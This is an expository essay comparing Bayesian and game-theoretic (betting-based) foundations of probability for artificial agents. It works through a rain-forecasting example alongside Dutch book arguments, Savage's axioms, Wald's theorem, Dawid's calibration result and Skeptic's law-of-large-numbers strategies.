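# Game-theoretic probability as a foundation for reasoning in artificial agents

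## What probability is and what an agent uses it for

Game-theoretic probability is a mathematical theory of uncertainty based on a betting game. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk developed it, and in *Q&A for Glenn Shafer* (2019), Shafer calls it "a complement, and sometimes an alternative" to the standard theory. In the game, Forecaster sets odds on what will happen next, Skeptic bets at those odds, and Reality decides the outcome. Skeptic starts with one unit of imaginary money and may never risk going into debt. If Skeptic still grows rich, that is evidence against Forecaster's odds.

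The standard theory assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. Many designers of artificial agents add Bayesian reasoning to this theory. The agent starts with a prior, which gives probabilities for everything it might observe, and revises them by a fixed rule as observations come in. Game-theoretic probability suggests instead that the agent issue forecasts and somebody else try to make money by betting against them. Whether this serves an artificial agent better depends on what the agent needs probabilities for.

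### An agent that forecasts rain

Suppose that every evening a program announces the probability of rain for the next day. Anyone who keeps the forecast can later compare it with the weather. The program also uses this probability to decide whether to cover fresh concrete on a building site, where covering costs 20 and rain on bare concrete does damage worth 100. The same probabilities therefore have to hold up when compared with the weather and lead to sensible decisions about the covers.

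Shafer and Vovk (2001) also use a nightly rain forecaster in *Probability and Finance as a Game*. Their Forecaster may be a person, or a program too complex and too often revised for anyone to write down as a mathematical rule.

### The basic terms

Two days have four possible outcomes: rain on both, rain then dry, dry then rain, and dry on both. Suppose the program gives them the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. This assignment is a *probability measure* because no number is negative, the numbers add up to 1, and the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. Rain on at least one day has probability 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, and rain on the first day has probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

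An *expected value* is an average in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The expected number of wet days is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.6. On the first day, leaving the concrete bare has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and covering it costs 20, so the program should cover it. By the same calculation, it should cover the concrete whenever the forecast is above 20%.

*Conditioning* is the Bayesian rule for learning. When it rains on the first day, the program removes the two outcomes in which that day is dry and divides the probabilities of the other two, 0.2 and 0.1, by their sum, 0.3. The probability of rain on the second day rises from 0.3 to 2/3. The only new input is the fact that it rained, and the original four probabilities already determined how the program would respond to it.

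Data are *exchangeable* when reordering them doesn't change their probability. In the example, "rain then dry" and "dry then rain" both have probability 0.1, so the two days are exchangeable, even though rain on one makes rain on the other more likely. Real weather over longer stretches is not exchangeable, because rain comes in spells. Two wet days followed by two dry ones are more probable than wet, dry, wet, dry, although both sequences contain two wet days.

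Suppose model A gives rain a 60% chance every day and model B gives it 30%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability A gave to what happened divided by the probability B gave to it. After a wet day the ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. If the next day is dry, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.7 and falls to about 1.14. A Bayesian who began with even odds between the models now has odds of about 1.14 to 1 in favour of A.

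This figure is also a gambler's wealth. At B's prices, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.30, and a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry costs 0.70. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and each day spends 60% of their current wealth on rain tickets and 40% on dry tickets has 2 units after the wet day and 1.14 after the dry day that follows.

*Misspecification* means that none of the agent's models is true. Suppose the program has only two models, one with rain on 20% of days and the other on 40%, but it rains on 70% of days. Conditioning will move nearly all the weight to the 40% model, the closer of the two, and the forecast will stay near 40% however long the wet weather lasts. A gambler who buys rain tickets at 0.40 will gain an average of 0.30 on each.

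*Calibration* is agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies. If the program forecasts a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it is calibrated at that level if rain falls on about thirty of them, but not if it falls on fifty. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Where rain falls on 30% of all days, a program that forecasts 30% every evening is calibrated, but it spends 20 a day covering the concrete, while a program that always forecast the weather correctly would spend an average of 6 a day.

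*Regret* measures how much worse the agent did than a stated comparison strategy on the same events. If the program's decisions over a hundred days cost 1,500, and the rule "cover whenever the barometer falls" would have cost 1,200, the program's regret against that rule is 300, or 3 a day. Calculating this doesn't require a true model of the weather. But low regret is only evidence of good decisions if the comparison strategy is a good one.

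### From the problem of points to the betting game

In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how two gamblers should divide the stakes of a game they break off early. *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) gives an example in which Peter and Paul play for 64 pistoles, Peter needs one more round to win, and Paul needs two. Fermat imagined that they play two more rounds whatever happens, counted four equally possible cases, found that Paul wins in one, and gave him a quarter of the money, 16 pistoles. Pascal accepted the answer but not the reasoning, because the game ends if Peter wins the next round. He worked backwards instead. If Paul wins the next round he is level with Peter, a position worth 32 pistoles, so at the outset he has an even chance of 0 or 32, which is worth 16. The paper traces probability as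 measure to Fermat's count and probability as price to Pascal's calculation. The two ideas may not have been so separate, since according to *chance combinatorics*, a history from outside the authors' circle, the early theory counted chances to determine which wagers were fair. Mathematicians nevertheless built on counting. They came to define a probability as the share of favourable cases among equally likely ones, Émile Borel and others extended the counting of cases to the measuring of sets, and in 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov set out the result in six axioms. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) recounts that he gave no argument of principle for the sixth, which matters only for infinite collections of events, and adopted it because researchers had found it expedient.

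Richard von Mises had meanwhile tried to build the theory on frequency. In 1919 he proposed that probability is about "collectives", infinite sequences in which the frequency of heads, say, settles to a limit and keeps that limit in every subsequence picked out by looking only at earlier terms. The second condition excludes the sequence 101010…, in which a gambler who bets on every other term always wins. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) describes how Abraham Wald made these axioms consistent by admitting only a countable list of selection rules, and how Jean Ville then showed that they were still too weak. For any such list, there is a collective in which the frequency of heads approaches 1/2 without ever dropping below it, and classical probability gives this behaviour probability zero. Ville fixed this by letting the gambler vary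 the stakes as well as choose the trials, an idea he traced to Laplace in *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), a 1955 text translated by Shafer. If a coin lands 55% one way, but nobody knows which way, a gambler at even odds can bet 1 on heads and then, only if heads comes up, 2 on heads again, for an expected gain of 0.01. Ville called the gambler's running capital a martingale. He showed that for every event of probability zero, some strategy starts with one unit, never risks debt, and increases its capital without limit if the event happens. His 1939 book found few readers, but one of them, Joseph Doob, made martingales a central tool inside measure theory, which by the 1950s was the setting for almost all work in the field. Shafer and Vovk's first book revived the betting game as a foundation in its own right in 2001, and their *Game-theoretic foundations for probability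 and finance* (2019) added a general abstract theory.

### Two disputes

Arguments about how agents should use probability often confuse two largely unrelated disputes. One is mathematical and concerns what a probability is. The other is methodological and concerns whether an agent should hold a prior and condition on what it observes, or issue forecasts that someone else tests.

Kolmogorov's side treats a probability as the measure of a set, while Ville's successors treat it as a price, the smallest stake from which Skeptic can make sure of having 1 if the event happens. If Paul bets everything on himself in two rounds and wins both, he turns 16 pistoles into 64, so a ticket that pays 1 if he wins both rounds costs 1/4. In measure theory, the law of large numbers for a fair coin is that the sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 have measure one. CIMAT's *Game-theoretic probability*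 explains that the game-theoretic versions of such theorems instead provide a way of betting against the predicted event, here the convergence to 1/2. If the event fails to happen, the bettor ends up with many times the money at risk, or even infinitely many times as much.

Shafer and colleagues report that the two definitions give the same numbers for bounded payoffs when Forecaster follows a fixed rule that supplies a full probability distribution for the next outcome after every possible past. The game's price for such a payoff then equals its expected value under the corresponding measure. A rain program that runs on one fixed model therefore gains or loses nothing by using one definition instead of the other.

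The definitions no longer agree when no such rule exists. The game uses only the forecasts that Forecaster announced and the weather that followed. This agrees with a principle that the statistician A. Philip Dawid proposed in the 1980s, that one should judge a forecaster on only those two records. A measure theorist would naturally read the nightly forecasts as conditional probabilities from one distribution that existed at the start. Shafer and Vovk object that nobody wrote that distribution down, because the forecaster learns on the job and uses information from outside any model. The forecaster doesn't build one along the way either, since that would take probabilities for tomorrow given pasts that never occurred.

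The objection has some force, but it is not a refutation, because a measure theorist can still work with the whole class of distributions that fit the announced forecasts. Shafer and colleagues find this approach awkward in practice, because people then apply statistical results where they need not hold. They also find it philosophically awkward, because it is unclear what it means to say that quantities nobody has modelled follow some unknown probability distribution. Still, they do not call it impossible, and they concede that some topics, such as ergodic theory (the study of long-run averages in evolving systems), belong by nature to measure theory.

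The dispute about method concerns what an agent's probabilities should be judged against. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) compares three kinds of statement. A Bayesian concludes that, assuming some model, the observations make a hypothesis unlikely. A statistician in the tradition of Jacob Bernoulli concludes that the observations would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true. A bettor reports how a bet against the hypothesis came out. The paper favors the bettor's report, partly because everyone remembers that a winning bet may have been luck. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) extends betting tests from statistical hypotheses to forecasting systems of any kind, so they also apply to the rain program.

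Choosing between betting and measure theory as the mathematical basis for probability does not settle whether outcomes can show a probability to be wrong. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern Bayesian thinking, defined probabilities by betting odds, and Bayesians still argue that anyone whose odds break the rules of probability is exposed to a certain loss. For de Finetti the odds expressed the risks a person would take, and Shafer and Vovk note that on this view no outcome can refute them. Kolmogorov, who formulated the measure-theoretic axioms, was a frequentist. He held that an event of very small probability will not happen, so experience can show a probability to be wrong. An engineer may therefore prefer the betting definition and still keep a Bayesian prior, or use measure theory and have every forecast tested from outside the agent.

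Shafer and Vovk's framework allows both attitudes. The hypothesis that Skeptic cannot get rich plays no part in de Finetti's attitude. For weather forecasts, Shafer and Vovk think the hypothesis may be anything from a working assumption to a well-supported claim. They add that a forecaster may be happy to offer odds to peers but unwilling to offer the same odds to people who know more, so a claim that nobody can get rich against a set of forecasts, and any outside test of that claim, has to specify what the bettors know.

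Skeptic can bet against a Bayesian program's forecasts as against any others, so the Bayesian and game-theoretic methods are compatible over much of their range. They differ on belief change, calibration, monitoring and decisions. The first issue is whether an agent must condition when evidence arrives, or may revise its forecasts in some other way as long as nobody can get rich betting against them. The second is whether it can be calibrated without a true model of the weather. The third is how far people can trust an alarm from a running system if they look at the results as often as they like and stop when they choose. The fourth is whether a program whose forecasts withstand Skeptic's bets will cover the concrete on the right days, even if every one of its models is wrong.

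## The case for the Bayesian agent

Bayesians hold that an agent without a prior, or one that learns by some rule other than conditioning, does badly by its own standards. The oldest argument is that inconsistent betting odds expose an agent to certain loss. It goes back to de Finetti and, independently, to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage replaced bets with preferences and derived probabilities from them. The British statistician Dennis Lindley argued that, since Bayesian probability follows from axioms, anyone who rejects it should say which axiom is wrong. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, try to make this challenge answerable.

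### Prices that lose money for certain

Suppose the rain program treats its probabilities as prices and assigns 0.60 to rain and 0.50 to no rain. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0.50 for one that pays 1 if it stays dry. An opponent who sells it both tickets collects 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the program gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. If its prices were 0.40 and 0.50, the opponent would buy both tickets from it for 0.90 and again make 0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a *Dutch book*.

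The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives similar recipes for the other rules of probability. They guarantee a loss to any agent that prices a ticket below 0, prices a certainty at anything but 1, or prices a "rain or snow" ticket at anything but the sum of the two separate tickets' prices when rain and snow can't both happen. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

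The argument assumes that the agent will buy or sell a bet at the same price. Pawitan and Lee compare this to dividing a cake, where one child cuts and the other chooses. Someone who may end up on either side of a bet has a reason to name the price they think fair. The argument also assumes that bets acceptable one at a time are acceptable together. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might take either of two 2-dollar bets but not both.

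An agent can also refuse to bet, and if an opponent took the other side of every bet, the agent would be certain to gain. Many Bayesians therefore follow Ramsey and treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. For example, the program with prices of 0.60 and 0.50 values a guaranteed payoff of 1 at 1.10 when it is split into two tickets. The encyclopedia finds this reading defensible, given substantial assumptions about how beliefs guide choices, but rejects the idea that breaking the rules must cost money. An artificial agent that computes its decisions from its probabilities meets the main assumption by design.

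De Finetti also gave a version of the argument that uses penalties instead of bets. Each forecast's penalty is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.60 for rain and 0.50 for no rain receive a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if it rains and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if it stays dry. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, receive lower totals in both cases, 0.405 and 0.605. Lindley extended the result to a broad class of penalties in 1982.

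### Changing beliefs over time

These arguments concern prices at one moment. The philosopher David Lewis extended them to learning, in an argument that Paul Teller first reported in 1973. In the two-day example, the program assigns probability 0.3 to rain on the first day and 0.2 to rain on both days. If the first day is wet, conditioning would therefore raise the probability of rain on the second day to 2/3. Suppose the program plans to raise it only to 1/2. Before the first day, an opponent sells it three tickets, each at a price that is fair by the program's own probabilities.

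| Ticket | Price | Payment if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | 12 | 60 |
| First day dry | 28 | 40 |
| First day wet | 3 | 10 |

The program has paid 43 for the three tickets. If the first day is dry, it receives 40 and loses 3. If the first day is wet, it receives 10 from the third ticket. It now values the first ticket at 30, half of 60, and sells it back to the opponent at that price, so again it loses 3. The first two tickets together are a bet on second-day rain that costs 40 and is refunded if the first day is dry. After a wet first day, the program sells this bet for 30 and loses 10. The third ticket, which costs 3 and pays 10 if the first day is wet, changes the result to a loss of 3 in either case.

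Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that no such scheme works against an agent that conditions. But Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the opponent has to know the program's plan before the first day. An agent that fixes no rule beforehand and reconsiders when rain comes gives the opponent nothing to exploit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, Lewis's argument counts against committing in advance to a rival rule but doesn't show that anyone must have a rule. Gallow considers such arguments for conditioning invalid, and Vovk has his own reply to Lewis. The opponent's need to know the plan in advance protects a person more than a program whose update rule is fixed in its code, because that program has a plan from the start.

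Another of the four arguments in *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) concerns the decisions an agent will make after learning. Suppose the program has to decide whether to cover the concrete on the second day. If it ignores the first day's weather, its forecast stays at 30% and it covers the concrete, at a cost of 20. If it conditions on that weather, it covers the concrete after a wet day but leaves it uncovered after a dry one, when the probability of rain is 1/7. By its own prior, the expected cost of conditioning is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100/7 = 16. No other plan for using the first day's weather has a lower expected cost by that prior, although the prior may be wrong.

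### Savage's axioms

Betting arguments take money as the measure of what an agent cares about. Savage started instead from an agent that ranks *acts*. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world: leaving the concrete bare leads to damage if it rains and to no cost if it doesn't. He imposed seven axioms on the ranking:

- P1: The agent can compare any two acts, and if it ranks f at least as high as g and g at least as high as h, it ranks f at least as high as h.
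- P2: If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, those shared consequences make no difference to their ranking.
- P3: The ranking of consequences is the same whatever the state of the world.
- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- P5: The agent prefers some consequence to some other.
- P6: If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing either act on any one of them leaves the preference intact.
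- P7: If the agent ranks every consequence of g at least as high as the whole act f, it ranks g at least as high as f. This axiom matters only when there are infinitely many consequences.

Savage proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks acts by expected utility, using a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function that assigns numbers to consequences. Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, sketches how to derive the probabilities from the agent's preferences. Suppose a coin is tossed ten times and the agent is equally willing to bet on each of the 1,024 possible sequences. If it prefers betting on rain to betting on any 307 of the sequences, but doesn't prefer it to betting on 308, its probability of rain lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow the range. The method needs events of arbitrarily small probability, so the theorem doesn't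 apply to a finite set of states, such as the four outcomes of the two-day example taken alone.

P2 is the most contested axiom. Baccelli and Hartmann explain in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage motivated P2 and P3 by an informal principle. By this principle, a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the election should buy it now. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented choices that challenge P2. One choice is between 500,000 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 2,500,000, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The other is between an 11% chance of 500,000 and a 10% chance of 2,500,000. Most people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance at the larger prize in the second.

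The conflict appears in a lottery with a hundred numbers. In the first choice, numbers 12 to 100 pay 500,000 under either option, and in the second they pay nothing under either. The two choices are identical on numbers 1 to 11, so P2 requires the same preference in both. Savage first chose as most people do, then changed his second answer and wrote, "I have corrected an error". Pawitan and Lee ask why he didn't change the first answer instead, since the axiom requires only that the two agree.

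Savage treated the axioms as standards for rational choice, so common violations don't refute them. Someone can still answer Lindley by rejecting an axiom, such as the requirement that an agent be able to compare every pair of acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* also point out that the probabilities derived in the theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs. A program could satisfy all seven axioms without storing a prior, and the axioms don't require its probabilities to fit the weather.

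### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald, who had earlier repaired von Mises's theory of collectives, arrived at Bayesian procedures differently, by asking how much a decision procedure would lose on average under each model that might be true. Suppose a building site is either in a wet place, where it rains on 50% of days, or in a dry one, where it rains on 10%. The program can consult an old record that lists 70% of wet places and 20% of dry places as wet. Covering the concrete still costs 20, and leaving it bare costs an average of 50 in a wet place and 10 in a dry one.

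| Procedure | Average cost, dry place | Average cost, wet place |
|---|---|---|
| Always cover | 20 | 20 |
| Never cover | 10 | 50 |
| Cover if the record reads "wet" | 12 | 29 |
| Cover if the record reads "dry" | 18 | 41 |

The last procedure costs more than the third in both places, so nobody has a reason to use it. A Bayesian who gives the wet place a prior probability of 0.3 will choose the third, which has an expected cost of 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 29 = 17.1. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved more generally that, under some conditions, for every procedure that is not the best choice under any prior, some Bayesian procedure costs no more under any of the models.

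The result holds when there are finitely many models and the attainable losses form a closed set that is bounded from below. According to *Bayes class and Wald class*, the version in Wald's 1950 book essentially assumes that the range of models is compact (all rain frequencies from 0 to 1 inclusive, for example) and that small changes in the model produce small changes in loss, uniformly over the decisions. The theorem compares procedures only under the listed models. It also doesn't select a prior. Always covering is the Bayesian choice for someone nearly sure the place is wet, and never covering is the Bayesian choice for someone nearly sure it is dry. An engineer may therefore find a good procedure by other means and only later learn that some prior would have led to it.

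### A bound for every sequence

A short derivation shows that a Bayesian's forecasts will be good on the weather that actually occurs, which neither Savage nor Wald showed. It uses *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. A forecast of 90% rain has a log loss of 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities that the nightly forecasts gave to what happened, so the total log loss is −ln of that product.

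Suppose the program holds a list of models P₁, P₂ and so on, with prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. Its probability for a sequence x is the mixture M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For a model P with weight w,

M(x) ≥ w P(x), and therefore −ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w).

The program's total loss exceeds the model's by at most ln(1/w). For w = 1/1000 this is 6.9, or less than 0.007 a day over a thousand days. A program that starts with a thousand equally weighted models will therefore do almost as well as the best of them, even though the best one isn't known in advance. The result depends on conditioning, which makes the product of the nightly forecasts equal M(x).

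The bound holds on every sequence without assuming that any of the models is true, even if an adversary chooses the weather after reading the forecasts. It also holds after any number of days. In the betting game, a Skeptic who bets according to model P against the program has capital P(x)/M(x), which never exceeds 1/w. With a thousand equally weighted models, Skeptic can't raise his capital above 1,000 by betting according to any one of them.

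If the program allows every rain frequency between 0 and 1 and spreads its prior evenly, each single frequency has zero weight and this bound sets no limit, but a similar one still holds. By the formula in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, the program gives a particular sequence of n days with k wet ones the probability 1/((n + 1)C), where C is the number of ways to arrange the k wet days among the n. A model with a fixed frequency gives all C arrangements the same probability, so each has probability at most 1/C. The program's excess loss is therefore at most ln(n + 1), which is again 6.9 after a thousand days.

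The Bayesian agent is compared only with the models on its list. A program that gives equal weight to two models, one forecasting a 20% chance of rain each day and the other 40%, has a total log loss at most 0.69 higher than the better model's. But if it rains on seventy days in a hundred, the 40% model loses about 18 more than a steady forecast of 70%.

### What needs a grain of truth

Other Bayesian results depend on where the data come from. They usually require the prior to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive weight to the true distribution. One such result is the *merging of opinions*, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P be the program's prior and Q the true distribution, and suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, a condition called *absolute continuity*. Then, with probability one under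 Q, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event, conditional on the data so far, shrinks to zero. A grain of truth is enough for absolute continuity, because if the prior gives Q weight w, then P is at least w times Q, and P can give an event probability zero only if Q does too.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio of Q to P, which under Q converges to a finite positive value. If P and Q still disagreed noticeably about the future, further observations would keep changing the ratio. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement about which events are possible. They report that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the theorem in 1993 to conclude that players in a repeated game will come to agree about the game's future course.

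Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) show in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. If it rains each day independently with probability 65%, the long-run frequency of rain is certain to be 65%, but a program whose prior is spread evenly over all frequencies gives that exact figure probability zero. No finite amount of data changes this, though the program's forecasts for the next day can still converge to the true probability. In QuantEcon's simulation of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, two agents start with forecasts of 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 0.01, but their probabilities for some event in the whole future still differ by 0.23.

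A Bayesian agent's posterior can converge to the truth only if the truth is among the agent's models. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes the standard case, in which the posterior concentrates on the true parameter value and the forecasts approach the true probabilities, provided that the data can identify that value and the prior covers the whole range of parameters. If the list of models is finite, the true one must have positive prior weight.

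Savage's axioms alone don't guarantee that agents' opinions will merge, because they don't include Kolmogorov's assumption about infinite collections of events. Pomatto and colleagues construct priors that satisfy the axioms but let two agents whose opinions start out compatible disagree forever.

Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, does without a true distribution. Two forecasters each face their own Skeptic, and the Skeptics coordinate their bets. If one forecaster gives rain a 60% chance every day and the other 30%, the Skeptics can make the product of their capitals grow by 10% a day whether or not it rains. After a hundred days the product has grown nearly 14,000-fold, so at least one Skeptic has multiplied its capital by about 118 or more. If neither Skeptic gets rich, the forecasts must have come close together.

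### Certain of its own calibration

Dawid's main theorem is that a Bayesian must expect its own forecasts to be well calibrated. Suppose a tester selects days by any rule that depends only on what is known the evening before, such as all days with a forecast near 30% or all days that follow a wet one. If the selected days never run out, then under the program's prior, the gap between the frequency of rain and the average forecast on those days tends to zero with probability one. The proof adds up the forecast errors on those days with steadily shrinking weights. Under the prior, this sum is a martingale whose variance never exceeds π²/24, so it converges, which implies that the average error tends to zero.

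The theorem holds for every prior that obeys the rules of probability, including bad ones. The program with only the 20% and 40% models assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, even where it rains on 70% of days. In a published comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gave another coherent example, a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Critics therefore argue that certainty of calibration follows from the prior alone and is no evidence about the weather.

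Dawid thought the result destructive for the theory of coherence. Miscalibration is common, and no realistic forecaster would rule it out, yet a coherent forecaster has to give it probability zero. This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, Lindley's name for the principle that anything that might happen should have a probability above zero. The program also cannot correct itself. Suppose rain has followed only 20% of its 30% forecasts, and its next forecast is again 30%. The program reached that figure by conditioning on data that included this record, so lowering it to 20% would mean abandoning the prior. Dawid doubted that any prior could avoid the problem by taking full account of its own record, and Oakes (1985) proved that no such self-calibrating prior exists.

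Kadane accepted the theorem and found nothing unreasonable in it. He argued that stating a full prior would require anticipating all future data and discoveries, which no person can do, but that someone who had done so could reasonably expect to learn all there is to learn in the infinite future. He added that no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects limiting frequencies as a standard for judging the probability of an event. These replies defend coherence as a standard of consistency, but they give someone who relies on a program's forecasts no reason to be as confident in them as the program's probabilities imply.

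Dawid considered the dilemma harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because people use such a system only tentatively and will modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with what happens. Engineers can treat an artificial agent the same way, provided someone outside the agent compares its forecasts with outcomes and has the authority to replace its prior. Dawid conceded that nothing guarantees the replacement will be better calibrated.

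## The case for defining probability by betting

To judge whether an agent's forecasts have failed, outsiders need a standard that doesn't depend on the agent's prior. Game-theoretic probability builds such a standard into the definition of probability. Its supporters argue that a betting game is enough to define probabilities, prove the main theorems about them and test them against observations, without assuming that the data come from a probability distribution.

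### The protocol

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, set out the game for events that either happen or don't. Skeptic starts with capital K₀ = 1. In its simplest form, day n goes as follows:

1. Forecaster announces a probability pₙ between 0 and 1.
2. Skeptic announces a stake sₙ, which may be positive, negative or zero.
3. Reality announces the outcome yₙ, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry.
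4. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

Skeptic must choose his stakes so that his capital cannot fall below 0, whatever Reality does.

The stake is a number of tickets, each of which costs pₙ and pays 1 if it rains. A negative stake means Skeptic sells tickets. Suppose the forecast is 0.3 and Skeptic has 1 unit. If he buys two tickets for 0.60, he will have 2.4 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't. Under the no-debt rule, he can buy at most 1/0.3 tickets, about 3.33, which would leave him with 3.33 units if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. He can sell at most 1/0.7, about 1.43.

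The players see one another's moves, and the rules don't limit what else they know. Forecaster can use satellite pictures, and Reality can decide the weather after seeing the forecast and the stake. Shafer (2023) adds in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* that the players may collaborate, and that one person may play both Forecaster and Skeptic.

### Upper and lower probability

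The *upper probability* of an event is the smallest starting stake from which Skeptic can guarantee having at least 1 if the event happens, without risking debt. The *lower probability* is 1 minus the upper probability that the event does not happen. It is also the most Skeptic could pay for a ticket on the event and still be sure of not losing money, given suitable bets at Forecaster's prices.

Take the event that it rains on both of two days, and suppose everyone knows that the program will forecast 0.3 for the first day, then 2/3 after a wet day and 1/7 after a dry one. Skeptic can work backwards, as Pascal did. After a wet first day, a ticket on second-day rain costs 2/3, so he needs 2/3 by then. After a dry first day, he needs nothing. A starting stake of 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 is therefore enough. He spends it on two-thirds of a ticket for the first day. If it rains, he has 2/3, which buys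 one whole ticket for the second day.

For the lower probability, Skeptic has to guarantee 1 if at least one day is dry. He needs 1 after a dry first day and 1/3 after a wet one, which costs 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. The lower probability of two wet days is therefore 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which equals both the upper probability and the probability in the program's prior.

The upper and lower probabilities differ when nobody knows the second forecast in advance. Suppose the program will use new satellite data, and its makers promise only that its forecast after a wet day will be between 0.5 and 0.8. After a wet first day, Skeptic may need as much as 0.8 to guarantee 1 if the second day is also wet, so the upper probability of two wet days is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Guaranteeing 1 if at least one day is dry costs 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the lower probability of two wet days is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. Without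 any promise about the second forecast, the upper probability would be 0.3 and the lower probability 0.

Shafer and Vovk think only probabilities near 0 or 1 mean anything in isolation. If an event has upper probability 0.001, Skeptic can multiply his money by a thousand if it happens, so its occurrence would count heavily against the forecasts. A single forecast of 0.24 for rain rules out neither rain nor dry weather. Such forecasts mean something only in aggregate, through the law of large numbers.

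### The law of large numbers

In the betting game, the law of large numbers is the claim that Skeptic has a strategy that never risks debt and makes him infinitely rich unless the average outcome and the average forecast converge. Vovk and colleagues give a short proof, using a strategy from Shafer and Vovk's first book.

Let eₙ = yₙ − pₙ be the error of the forecast on day n. Suppose Skeptic always buys ε tickets for each unit of his capital, where ε is a small number that he fixes in advance. Each day multiplies his capital by 1 + εeₙ, so after n days

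Kₙ = (1 + εe₁)(1 + εe₂) … (1 + εeₙ).

Suppose this capital never rises above some number C. Take logarithms of both sides and use the inequality ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t², which holds for t between −1/2 and 1/2. Since no squared error exceeds 1,

ε(e₁ + … + eₙ) − ε²n ≤ ln C, and therefore (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n ≤ ε + ln C/(εn).

The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so if Skeptic's capital stays bounded, the frequency of rain cannot keep exceeding the average forecast by noticeably more than ε.

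Skeptic puts half of his capital into a second account and uses it to sell tickets in the same proportion, so that he can also profit from errors in the other direction. The following table gives his capital after a hundred days on which the program always forecast 30%, with ε = 0.2 and 0.5 in each account at the start.

| Wet days | Buying account | Selling account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 20.96 | 20.97 |
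| 30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 15.87 | 0.005 | 15.88 |

To profit from arbitrarily small errors, Skeptic divides his starting capital among infinitely many pairs of accounts, with ε equal to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the average error fails to converge to zero, the capital in at least one account has no upper limit. That capital might still rise and fall forever, so Skeptic runs copies of the whole strategy that start with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and he stops each copy when it holds 1 unit. If the strategy's capital has no upper limit, every copy eventually reaches 1 unit, and his total grows to infinity.

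Skeptic can also manage with one account. Kumon and Takemura (2005), in *On a simple strategy weakly forcing the strong law of large numbers*, let him stake his capital times the average error so far times a constant c of at most 1/2. For c = 1/2, they prove that after n days with average error ē,

ln Kₙ ≥ (nē² − ln n)/4 − 3/4.

If rain has exceeded the forecasts by an average of 0.2 over a thousand days, Skeptic has at least 1,800 units. His capital has no upper limit if the average error keeps returning to levels clearly above √(ln n/n), which is 0.083 after a thousand days and 0.030 after ten thousand.

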